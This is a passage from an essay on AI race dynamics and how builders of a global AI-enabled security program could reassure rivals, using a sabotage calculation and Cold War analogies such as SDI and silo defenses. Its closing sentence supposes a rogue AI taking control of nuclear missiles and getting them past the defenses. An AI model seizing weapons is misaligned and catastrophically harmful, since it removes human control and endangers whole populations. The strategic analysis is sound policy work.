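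Announcing the program works better if rivals believe the assurances that come with it. Otherwise, they mainly learn what to attack. But the builders can choose what to reveal. Inspectors could confirm that the interceptors have a short range and that there are only 10,000 of them without learning how far the builders' AI research has progressed. That would reassure rivals while giving them less of the information that makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

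Joint development would reduce a rival's losses the most, since the rival would own part of the result. But it is slow, and each partner could secretly keep a copy of the technology or leave with it. A partnership of the two strongest countries might frighten everyone else more than either country alone. Reagan offered to share SDI with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev replied at Reykjavik that he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States wouldn't even share equipment for dairies.

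An assurance doesn't have to be certain to work. In the sabotage example, let *g* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the builders will keep their guarantee. The rival's expected loss is 50 if they keep it and 100 if they break it, or 100 − 50*g* on average. Sabotage stops paying when

0.5 × 0.4 × (100 − 50*g*) < 15,

which means that *g* has to exceed 50 percent. Gorbachev's estimate was evidently lower.

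Promises about intentions do little to raise *g*, because a new government can have new intentions. Physical limits are more convincing if outsiders can inspect them and the owner would need years to remove them. For example, fixed interceptors around a city are easier to trust than mobile ones. Dividing authority over the program among several countries can also help, as long as the equipment is divided too. A rival is also likely to feel safer if it keeps some way to protect itself if the promise fails. Jervis gives the example of a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. This could have led more of them to stay, because they wouldn't have had to rush to leave before prices collapsed. Similarly, countries in a joint program could receive working copies of the defensive services to keep if the partnership broke up.

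In *Rethinking Our Options*, Drexler argues that a better understanding of what AI makes possible could bring seemingly opposed interests together. The United States and China could discuss assurances in the talks they agreed to hold in 2026. But no government has announced a program on the scale of Drexler's, so nobody has seen how a rival would respond to one.

Rivals may be hardest to reassure about nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, some arms controllers opposed missile defenses around cities but accepted them around missile silos, because protecting the silos preserved each side's ability to retaliate. Builders of a global security service could follow the same rule and design its defenses to let other countries' nuclear missiles through. Rivals would then have much less reason to attack the program, but a rogue AI that gained control of those missiles could also get them past the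 defenses.
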